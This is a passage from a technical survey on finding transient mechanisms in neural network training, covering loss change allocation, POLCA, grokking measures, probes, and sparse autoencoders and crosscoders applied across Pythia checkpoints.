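Here σ rises from 0 to 1, c is the starting loss, Δ₁ is the size of the fall, and Δ₂ is the size of the later rise. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how sudden the fall and rise are, and the times τ₁ and τ₂ are their midpoints, so the checkpoints to examine are those between τ₁ and τ₂. Two sigmoids always fit at least as well as one, so it is best to accept the second only if it also improves the fit in another run.

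Single-token curves are noisy, and a mechanism usually affects many tokens at once, so the next step is to group curves with similar shapes. HDBSCAN, a common clustering algorithm, finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters and sets isolated curves aside as outliers. The user chooses the minimum cluster size. If it is 150 and a vanished mechanism affected only 100 of the tested tokens, their curves could not form a separate cluster.

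Even a perfect clustering of these curves can miss a mechanism that stops helping with a token just as another starts, because the token's loss may not change.

### Loss changes by weight

The loss changes during training because the weights move, so each weight can be given a share of every change. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, called this Loss Change Allocation. The share of weight i at step t is

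A(t, i) = gᵢ(t)·(θᵢ(t+1) − θᵢ(t))

where θᵢ is the value of the weight and gᵢ is its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Suppose two weights have gradients of −2 and +1, and both increase by 0.1. Their shares are −0.2 and +0.1, so the loss falls by about 0.1, even though the second weight moved in a harmful direction.

The formula is exact only if the gradient stays constant during the step. For a better estimate, Lan and colleagues combined the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step in the proportions 1:4:1. They divided steps further until the error in each was below 0.001.

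In small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss were lowering it at an average step, and individual weights raised it almost half the time. A single weight briefly raising the loss is therefore normal. Sums over many weights and steps are more informative. In one network, the first and last layers raised the loss overall during training in all ten runs, while the other layers lowered it.

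*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) adds up each weight's shares of the change in loss between two chosen training steps. For a transient mechanism, this sum should be negative while the mechanism forms and positive while it disappears, if the researcher measures the loss on examples that depended on the mechanism.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since Lan and colleagues needed gradients over the whole training set at every step. Using only saved checkpoints takes less computation but leaves the weights' path between checkpoints unknown. That path affects how the change in loss is divided among the weights, though not the total change. Suppose the loss is x·y and both weights go from 0 to 1. If one weight moves first, the entire rise is allocated to the other. If they move together, each gets half. With widely spaced checkpoints, the shares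 depend on an assumed path that training probably didn't follow.

### Loss changes by direction

A mechanism usually depends on many weights changing together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, extended Loss Change Allocation to arbitrary directions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of changes across all the weights. They called the extension Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). It also treats each example separately:

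POLCA(x, b, t) = ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩·⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + ½·λ·⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩²

Here x is an example, b is a direction of length 1, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The first factor is how quickly the loss on x changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. The last term corrects for λ, the curvature of the loss on x along b. Kangaslahti and colleagues estimated λ from the curvature over the whole dataset, because calculating it for every example would take too much compute.

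The complete procedure has five steps:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply (the top eigenvector of the Hessian), leaving out anything already covered by earlier directions. These directions form the basis.
2. For each token and each direction in the basis, calculate POLCA between consecutive checkpoints.
3. Add up the values from the start of training. The running total is the projected loss, L_b(x, t), which starts at zero.
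4. Discard the directions and tokens whose projected loss rises overall.
5. Cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN, separately for each direction.

Because of the last step, a token can belong to different clusters along different directions, so a token that depends on two skills can appear in both groups.

#### Recovering the carry in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with three layers and 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The test set had 1,250 sums with four output digits each, or 5,000 tokens. Some digits require a carry from the column to their right. The clustering algorithm did not receive this information, so the experiment tested whether it would group those digits together.

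Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they involved a carry. At most 51.4% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens column in 45% of sums and the hundreds column in 49.5%, so choosing tokens from those columns at random would give about the same result. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% of the tokens involved a carry, and that cluster contained 73.6% of the carry tokens not set aside as outliers.

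They also counted clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning the curves changed pace most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

| Curves clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation for the 50 largest weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
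| POLCA with Hessian directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The first column of results slightly overstates POLCA's advantage, because it shows the best cluster found along up to 50 directions, whereas the ordinary loss gives only one set of curves to cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings based on how well they performed on this task. Random directions isolated carries nearly as well, which suggests that much of the gain came from splitting the loss along any directions, or from having more attempts. The main evidence for using Hessian directions is the late changes, which random directions almost entirely missed.

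#### Opposing groups in a Wikipedia model

The second test used a three-layer language model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of those had at least one cluster that could be described with one or two parts of speech. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed sudden changes only very early in training.

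Along one direction, when the projected loss fell for one of two clusters, it rose for the other, generally by less. One cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. These opposing changes are a small-scale example of the group B problem in a real language model, and the ordinary loss curves of both clusters were smooth.

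POLCA needs closely spaced checkpoints and a gradient for every token at each checkpoint. At the 20-step interval the paper describes for the addition model, 5,000 tokens over 10,000 training steps require 2.5 million token gradients. Kangaslahti and colleagues name the checkpoint frequency and the Hessian calculations as the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models.

#### Changing the filter to keep vanished mechanisms

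POLCA's filter is a serious problem when looking for mechanisms that disappeared, because it removes every direction along which the mean projected loss is higher at the end of training than at the start. Within each remaining direction, it also removes every token whose own projected loss rose. On average, this second step discarded 2,361 of 5,000 tokens per direction in the addition model and 6,656 of 12,600 in the Wikipedia model.

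The filter makes sense for finding what a model learned, because sharply curved directions often reflect weights swinging back and forth, and a direction with no lasting benefit probably reflects such swings. But a mechanism that vanished may have no lasting benefit either. The following is inferred from the published procedure, since none of the experiments involved a mechanism known to have vanished.

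Suppose a mechanism forms as the weights move along b and disappears as they move back. If nothing else changed, the projected loss would return to zero, and whether the filter kept the token would depend on noise. In practice, other weights change in the meantime, so the projected loss could end above or below zero. If the mechanism instead formed along one direction and disappeared along another, the filter would keep the fall in loss and discard the rise, so the mechanism would look permanent.

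A better filter for this purpose would measure, for each token and direction, how far the projected loss falls below zero at its lowest point (the gain) and how far it then rises by the end of training (the rebound). The filter would keep a curve if either exceeded a noise threshold, which is 0.5 in the examples below.

| Projected loss at four checkpoints | Gain | Rebound | Published filter | Modified filter |
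|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1.0, −1.8, −2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Keeps | Keeps as a lasting improvement |
| 0, −2.0, −1.0, +0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Discards | Keeps as a possible transient |
| 0, 0, +0.8, +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Discards | Keeps as a possible loss of something formed along another direction |
| 0, −0.2, +0.2, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Keeps | Discards as noise |

The choice of which directions to keep should follow the same rule, applied to individual tokens rather than their mean, because a mechanism that helped only a few tokens hardly affects the mean. Large oscillations would still pass, so smoothing each curve over several swings first would help. A second training run is another check. Its directions won't match the first run's, but a real transient should affect many of the same tokens.

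A token's projected loss sometimes rises along one direction while falling by the same amount along another. Its ordinary loss then stays flat, even though the network may be replacing one mechanism with another.

### Loss changes by mechanism

Grokking is the best-understood example of such a replacement. In the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, the training loss hardly moved while a general algorithm replaced the memorised answers. They revealed the change by removing the general algorithm's contribution from the outputs and, separately, removing everything else. Barak and colleagues had proposed measures of hidden progress in 2022 on theoretical grounds, but Nanda and colleagues derived theirs by working out how a trained network computes its answers.

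The algorithm treats addition as rotation. The network places each number on a circle, so that adding b to a means turning further round. It does this at several frequencies, wₖ = 2πk/113, where k is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. To answer a + b, the network:

1. represents a and b by their sines and cosines at each frequency;
2. combines these into the sine and cosine of wₖ(a + b);
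3. gives every possible answer c a logit made up of terms of the form cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

The cosine is largest when c is the correct answer. But at any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998 of the maximum, so one frequency is not enough to separate them clearly from the correct answer. The wrong answers that score nearly as high vary with the frequency, and only the correct answer scores highest at every frequency. The finished network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

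#### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues calculated the logits for all 113 × 113 pairs of inputs and used a Fourier transform to write them as a sum of waves in a and b. They then defined two new losses:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except a constant and the waves that depend on a + b at the key frequencies. It is low when the general algorithm works well by itself.
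- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low when memorisation alone can answer those pairs.

Excluded loss depends on the assumption that memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so removing five frequencies barely affects them. Nanda and colleagues used both measures to divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Ordinary losses | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
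|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Excluded loss falls and then rises, as one would expect from a transient mechanism. By the end of circuit formation, memorisation alone could no longer produce good answers on the training pairs. But the test loss was still high, even though the restricted loss had been falling for thousands of passes, so the remnants of memorisation were probably still worsening the answers to new pairs. The network's weights shrank most sharply during cleanup. The point at which memorisation disappeared therefore depends on whether one measures its benefit on the training pairs or its harm on new pairs.

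Further tests on the finished network suggest that little useful memorisation was left. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions through which the key frequencies reach the output, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would come from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they instead kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so whatever else remained was slightly harmful.

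They also found that grokking took much longer with less weight decay and did not happen without regularisation. The same phases appeared in other small models, including some with more layers or a different modulus. They did not test language models, and they note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and produced measures that apply to only one task.

#### The bias towards surviving mechanisms

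According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such measures from the mechanism in the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This is a poor way to discover an unknown transient mechanism, because researchers must understand a mechanism before they can isolate its contribution. Nanda and colleagues could track memorisation only as what remained after they removed the general algorithm.

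The same remainder would include anything else that vanished. With a modulus of 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the finished network used five. If it had also used frequency 20 for part of training, restricted loss would leave out that contribution. Excluded loss would include it and might be lower as a result, so a temporary version of the general algorithm would look like memorisation. The finished network's embedding, the table that turns each number into activations, did contain a sixth strong frequency that later layers barely used. It may be left over from an earlier circuit.

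*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) tracked every frequency in the embeddings of small networks as they learned modular addition. All were present at first because the initial weights were random, but only three to five survived training. Frequencies that started stronger were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate.

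This does not show that the other frequencies were ever part of a working mechanism. Ding and colleagues measured their strength in the embedding, not their effect on the answers, and most of them faded quickly. In a separate test, a network could not solve the task with one frequency and still had a high loss with two, but three brought the loss close to zero. A frequency that faded early and alone therefore probably never helped the network much.

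In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that depends only on the sum a + b. To calculate it, they averaged each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, and compared the variation in these averages with the neuron's total variation. The measure does not depend on which frequencies survive, so a frequency that helps and later disappears would count towards it while present.

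They tested the measure on 20 runs of a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 31, using an optimiser that takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a window they chose in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8% and accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100%. Over the same steps, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to at least 90%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations at different points in training, using only the training pairs. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did.

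The Fourier fraction still requires some knowledge of the task, namely that the answer depends only on a + b. It also combines all the frequencies, so one could fade while another grew without changing the total. Calculating the fraction separately for each frequency would reveal these changes.

A similar change would make restricted and excluded loss more useful for finding transients. Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies in turn from the finished network and measured the effect on the loss. Repeating this at every checkpoint would reveal any frequency that mattered only temporarily. A language model has no ready-made list of frequencies to remove. A researcher could instead use loss curves or POLCA to choose an intermediate checkpoint, identify the components responsible for the good predictions there, and define the two losses from those components rather than from those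 that remain in the final model.

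## Tracking what each checkpoint represents with probes and feature dictionaries

A loss curve can show that a network got better and then worse at some examples, but not what information it was using. Probes and feature dictionaries read that information from the activations. A probe tests for one property the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a noun is plural. A feature dictionary can find properties nobody thought to look for, but its results are easier to misread. With either method, information that has only moved elsewhere in the activations can seem to have disappeared.

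### Refitting a probe or freezing it

Refitting means training a new probe on each checkpoint's activations to test whether the property is readable from them at all. Freezing means training one probe at a single checkpoint and applying it unchanged to the others to test whether the property is still readable in the same place.

Suppose a yes-or-no property shifts the activations by +1 or −1 along some direction, and random variation in every direction has a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that reads along this direction is right 97.7% of the time. If training then turns the direction by an angle θ, the shift along the frozen probe's direction shrinks to ±cos θ, while the noise stays the same. The probe's accuracy becomes Φ(2·cos θ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

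| Angle turned | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 120° | 15.9% | 97.7% |

At 90 degrees, the frozen probe does no better than guessing, although the activations hold as much information as before. Accuracy well below chance suggests that the information is still present, because accuracy should be at chance if the information is gone.

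Feature directions do turn this much in real training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, most features' directions after about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions before it. They then turned more slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. A probe trained at step 512 and then frozen would therefore probably make it look as if the model had lost the property by step 2,000 when it hadn't. A probe trained on the last checkpoint and applied to earlier ones would date the property's first appearance too late.

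In the last checkpoint of each of their two Pythia models, Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions of about 50 long-lasting features with the directions those features had at step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.61 nats in the 410-million-parameter model, about as much as when they removed the features altogether. Yet the features had already been firing on much the same tokens at step 1,000.

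Using both kinds of probe separates these cases.

| Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The information is still in the same place |
| High | Low | The information has moved |
| Low | Low | This type of probe can no longer read the information |
| Low | High | The refit failed, perhaps for lack of data |

Only the third row suggests that the information has vanished.

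### Controls for a probe

The working definition of a transient mechanism needs a null level, m₀, and a margin for noise, ε. To estimate them, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels across the same activations, refits the probe, and repeats both steps perhaps ten times. The average score estimates m₀, and the spread helps to set ε. It is best to do this at every checkpoint, because a probe may fit noise more easily in some activations than in others.

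A checkpoint's probe score is poor evidence of a learned representation if it only matches the score from the untrained network at step 0. Even random layers preserve information about which token they received, so a probe at step 0 can detect any property that depends on the token alone, such as whether a word is plural. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* reports that features for single tokens are present from the first checkpoints, while features for broader concepts form gradually.

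A nonlinear probe, such as a small network with one hidden layer, tests whether the information has changed format. If a linear probe fails late in training and a nonlinear one succeeds, the information is still there but no longer lies along a single direction. Nonlinear probes fit noise more easily, so they need their own shuffled-label control.

A probe can also miss a signal because it has too little training data. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, a probe on a small Qwen model scored about 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens per activation dimension, and 0.215 with 600. Probes from different random seeds agreed closely even with the least data, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that a probe has enough data. When a signal seems to disappear, refitting the probe with two or three times as much data is a good first check.

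### A signal that faded in one Pythia model

The same study refits probes across checkpoints to follow a signal about decision quality. Here that means how well the model predicts each token, beyond what its own confidence already shows. The measurement has four steps:

1. For each token in a sample of Wikipedia text, record the model's loss, its confidence (the highest probability it gave to any token) and the size of the activation vector.
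2. Predict the loss from confidence and activation size with a linear regression, and label each token by whether its real loss was above or below the prediction.
3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the activations of one layer.
4. On held-out text, calculate the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the losses, after removing what confidence and activation size explain from both.

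Without the controls, much of the correlation would simply reflect confidence. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the controls lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, and across 14 models they removed 60% of it on average. A stricter score also removes whatever a small network can predict about the loss from the last layer's activations.

The study compares Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers and 8 attention heads per layer, with Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. Both represent each token with 2,048 numbers. The study repeats the whole measurement at ten checkpoints, using the layer with the strongest signal. Eight of the ten checkpoints appear below.

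| Step | 1B, main score | 1B, stricter score | 1.4B, main score | 1.4B, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.079 | 0.297 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.099 | 0.314 | 0.113 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.097 | 0.254 | 0.098 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.023 | 0.123 | 0.019 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.011 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.133 | 0.214 | 0.092 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.013 |
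| 143,000 | 0.246 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.003 |

The signal weakened in both models around step 16,000. It came back in the 1B model and stayed. In the 1.4B model, it came back at step 64,000 but later faded again, so someone who stopped checking at step 64,000 would have concluded that it had survived. The 1.4B model still predicted text better at the end of training, with a perplexity of 18.4 against 20.6 for the 1B model.

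Whether the signal vanished depends on which score is used. The study treats a main score of 0.15 or less as undetectable, and the 1.4B model ends at 0.106. But ten probes trained with shuffled labels averaged −0.002 (standard deviation 0.036), and the real probe scored higher than all ten. By the working definition, the main signal is weaker at the end but not absent. The stricter score is better evidence of a disappearance, since it falls from 0.113 to 0.003.

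The study's controls are good for the finished models but limited for earlier checkpoints. At the end of the 1.4B run, a nonlinear probe scored 0.172 on a separate test set, compared with 0.129 for the linear probe, so a change from a linear to a nonlinear format explains little of the loss. The study doesn't report this comparison or the shuffled-label control for earlier checkpoints. Its "random" baseline applies an untrained probe to a trained network, so it doesn't show how a trained probe would score on an untrained network.

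That gap matters because the signal was already strong at step 256, when the 1.4B model's perplexity was still 1,661. A probe at that point might mostly be distinguishing contexts followed by common words from contexts followed by rare ones. If so, the early and late signals could reflect different things. Probing step 0 would help rule this out.

The checkpoint data come from one training run per model, and the reported error bars reflect only seven starting points for the probe. The finished models provide some replication. The three with 24 layers and 16 heads (the 410M model and two versions of the 1.4B model) score between 0.100 and 0.106, while six others score between 0.208 and 0.382. No other model in the comparison has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the study cannot show which of the two matters.

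What faded is decodable information, so calling it a vanished mechanism would require an ablation.

### Fitting one dictionary per checkpoint

The usual feature dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each activation vector x, it calculates:

f = TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The encoder W_enc scores every feature, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec reconstructs the activation x as x̂, the sum of the remaining features' directions, each multiplied by its score. Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x. Each feature has a firing pattern, which is the set of tokens that activate it, and a direction, which is its column of W_dec.

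*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used SAEs to find where concepts emerge across checkpoints, layers and model sizes. Finding what disappeared requires following individual features from one checkpoint to the next. But separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at one checkpoint has no connection to feature 500 at the next.

Stecher and colleagues paired features by their firing patterns:

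1. Train one SAE for each layer and checkpoint. They used four layers and seven checkpoints, with 32 features active at a time.
2. Run every SAE on the same 20,000 token positions and record how strongly each feature fires.
3. Count a feature as alive if it fires on at least 0.5% of the positions, which is 100 of them.
4. For two consecutive checkpoints, correlate the activations of every earlier feature with those of every later one.
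5. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and accept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.
6. Count an unpaired later feature as a birth and an unpaired earlier feature as a death. A chain of accepted pairs is one feature's life history.

Because this compares when features fire and ignores their directions, a rotation does no harm. The pairing rule does affect the result. Take two earlier features, A and B, and two later ones, X and Y, with these correlations:

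| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If A is paired with X, its closest match, B is left with Y, and their similarity of 0.1 is below the threshold. B then counts as a death and Y as a birth. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives the highest total similarity, and both features survive.

Small matching errors also add up. This study has five transitions from step 1,000 to the last checkpoint. If a feature that never changes has a 90% chance of being matched at each one, about 41% of such features will seem to disappear.

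### What the life histories show

The features that survived were mostly broad ones, meaning that their activity was spread over many tokens. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features alive at step 1,000 by firing entropy, which measures this spread. In the 160-million-parameter model, 43% of the top quarter lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. In the 410-million-parameter model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

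Part of that difference may come from the method. A narrow feature may fire on just over 100 of the 20,000 positions, so whether it counts as alive can depend on a few positions. Its correlation with a later feature is also calculated from fewer examples. A gap of 43% to 0.6% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the number of narrow features that actually died could be much lower than the number counted as dead.

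The study also tested whether long-lasting features matter more to the finished model. It classed features as persistent carriers if they were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. It compared them with two groups of about the same size: non-persistent roots, which are equally broad (each covers the firing patterns of at least ten other features) but lasted for fewer checkpoints, and leaves, which cover no other features. The researchers removed each group from all four layers at once and measured the rise in loss, in nats, with a 95% interval.

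| Group removed | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap considerably, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weak. The intervals are far apart in the larger model, but there, removing the leaves reduces performance more than removing the non-persistent roots, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that broad features contribute more.

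Unexpectedly, the effect in the smaller model comes from the 19 carriers that were hardest to interpret, many of which fired on broken characters and fragments of text. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats, although the interval runs from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32 changed the loss by 0.001.

All three groups come from the last checkpoint's dictionaries, so these results don't cover features that died earlier.

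### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

SAE-Track, the method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, initializes each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE. Feature 500 therefore keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next, so no matching step is needed.

A feature can keep the same number across checkpoints while its meaning changes. The paper examines 256 features in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Some kept responding to the same token, some started as noise and came to respond to a coherent group of tokens, and some shifted from one meaning to another. When a feature shifts, the loss of its old meaning can go unnoticed because the number is still in use. The examples that activate a feature most strongly therefore need checking at every checkpoint.

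The opposite error is also possible. Each later SAE is trained only briefly, so a feature might stay near its old direction after the network has stopped using it. The paper's SAEs behaved much like ones trained from scratch, which is reassuring about the dictionaries as a whole but less so about any single feature.

The same paper gives a measure of how well formed a feature is that compares the model's activations directly:

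M(t) = (average similarity among the feature's top examples) − (average similarity among random examples)

Both averages use the cosine similarity between activations at step t. If the top examples have an average similarity of 0.60 and random examples 0.20, M is 0.40. In the paper, the top examples, typically 25, are chosen at the last checkpoint, which suits features that survived. For a feature that may have vanished, they should be chosen at the checkpoint where it was strongest. If the feature did vanish, M should rise and then fall during training.

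### Crosscoders over several checkpoints

A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on several checkpoints together. The same text goes through all of them, giving activations x_c for each checkpoint c:

f = σ(Σ_c W_enc,c·x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c·f + b_dec,c

The encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature scores, f, with σ setting most of them to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list. Training also penalizes every feature at every checkpoint, based on its score times the length of its decoder direction there (its decoder norm). If a feature doesn't help to rebuild a checkpoint's activations, training reduces the penalty by shrinking the feature's norm there to nearly zero, so the norms indicate at which checkpoints a feature is present.

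With two checkpoints, the usual summary is a feature's norm at the second checkpoint divided by the sum of its norms at both. Norms of 0.9 and 0.1 give a ratio of 0.1, so the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint. Finding a transient feature takes at least three checkpoints, because its norm should be high in the middle and low at both ends.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three language models with about 1 billion parameters each. They chose the checkpoints by looking for changes in accuracy on subject–verb agreement and in the similarity of activations. In Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, then stayed stable.

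They also wanted to know when each feature affected the answers. A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form when the feature's score is set to zero. They estimated it from gradients, because removing every feature separately would take far more computation. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

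Some features of Pythia 1B had these shares after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
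| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The second feature looks transient, and accuracy would not have revealed it, because accuracy held steady after 4 billion tokens. The set of checkpoints has to include the last one, because from the first two alone, the effect of the feature for "man" would seem to have disappeared.

A share of zero can be misleading because Bayazit and colleagues set any average effect below 0.1 to zero before calculating the shares. Effects of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.09 at three checkpoints would become shares of 0, 1 and 0, and a nearly constant feature would look transient. The formula also ignores signs, so a feature that first helped and then did equal harm would seem unchanged. Listing the original effects beside the shares solves both problems.

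To check the shares, they removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time in Pythia and OLMo. The change in a feature's measured effect between two checkpoints correlated with its RelIE at about 0.95 on average, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for the decoder norms. RelIE should do well here, because it estimates the effect of this same kind of removal. The norms' weak results are more useful to know about. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, their correlation was only 0.316. Decoder norms are good for finding candidate features, but they are a poor substitute for measuring a feature's effect.

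The last checkpoint was also the hardest to reconstruct. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 at the three Pythia checkpoints. A feature that seems absent at the end might still be present in the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to capture.

#### A longer series and a disagreement

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints at once, in a middle layer of the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models. They found two main groups of features. Initialisation features were present in the random starting weights, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly decayed. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000. The initialisation features faded during training, but the network had never learned them, which is another reason to include step 0.

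Most emergent features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, counting a feature as present if its decoder norm is above 0.3. The share of checkpoints can differ from the share of training, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000. For example, a feature present from step 1,000 to step 34,000 would appear in 13 of the 21 checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards, or 62%, but last for less than a quarter of the run.

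Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the life histories. In the same 160-million-parameter model, Stecher and colleagues found that fewer than half of even the broadest features from step 1,000 survived. The two studies used different layers and followed different sets of features, but their different methods probably explain much of the gap. Separately trained dictionaries are likely to overcount deaths, because a feature that persists can fail to be matched between checkpoints. A crosscoder is likely to undercount them, because it uses one set of scores for all checkpoints, which favours continuity. A death that appears with both methods is therefore much more convincing.

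### How a dictionary invents a death

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds don't find exactly the same features. If the seed changes from one checkpoint to the next, some features will fail to match even if the network has not changed. Training two SAEs with different seeds on one checkpoint and matching their features measures this effect. If 70% of features match between seeds and 63% match between checkpoints, a rough estimate of the share that survived is 63/70, or 90%. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds and found that the number of persistent carriers varied by at most 12%. This shows that the count is stable, but not that each seed found the same features.

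An activity threshold can cause a small decline to be counted as a death. With a limit of 100 positions, a feature that drops from 105 to 95 counts as dead, while one that drops from 2,000 to 200 counts as alive. Plotting the firing rate shows the difference. A researcher can also repeat the count with thresholds of, say, 0.1% and 1%, and set aside any death that depends on the threshold.

A feature may also split. Suppose one feature responds to all plural nouns, and the next dictionary has separate features for people, animals and objects. One-to-one matching can pair the old feature with only one of these, and if none has a correlation of at least 0.5 with it, the old feature counts as dead. The researcher can test for a split by predicting the old feature's activations from a combination of several new ones. A good prediction means that the feature split. Crosscoders can have the same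 problem, although Ge and colleagues saw it only rarely, among highly active features. In a crosscoder, the sign of a split is that one feature's norm shrinks while the norm of another feature with a similar direction and firing pattern grows.

Finally, activations can be too alike for a dictionary to tell them apart. This is a particular risk early in training, when a network may predict the same few common words in almost every context. It might explain the sudden drop and recovery of the initialisation features around step 128, though nobody has tested this. The measure M helps reveal the problem because it subtracts the similarity of random examples. If a feature's top examples have a similarity of 0.95 and random ones have 0.94, the difference is only 0.01, which gives a dictionary very little to distinguish them by at that checkpoint.

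The clearest known case came late in the training of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. In its last layer, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling. Stecher and colleagues traced the drop to the shape of the activations rather than to a mass loss of features. The activations' effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially, fell from 84 to 28 and then to 13 by the end of training. The few features left fired on every token. Training the SAE on ten times as much data raised the number of active features at the last checkpoint only from 37 to 38.

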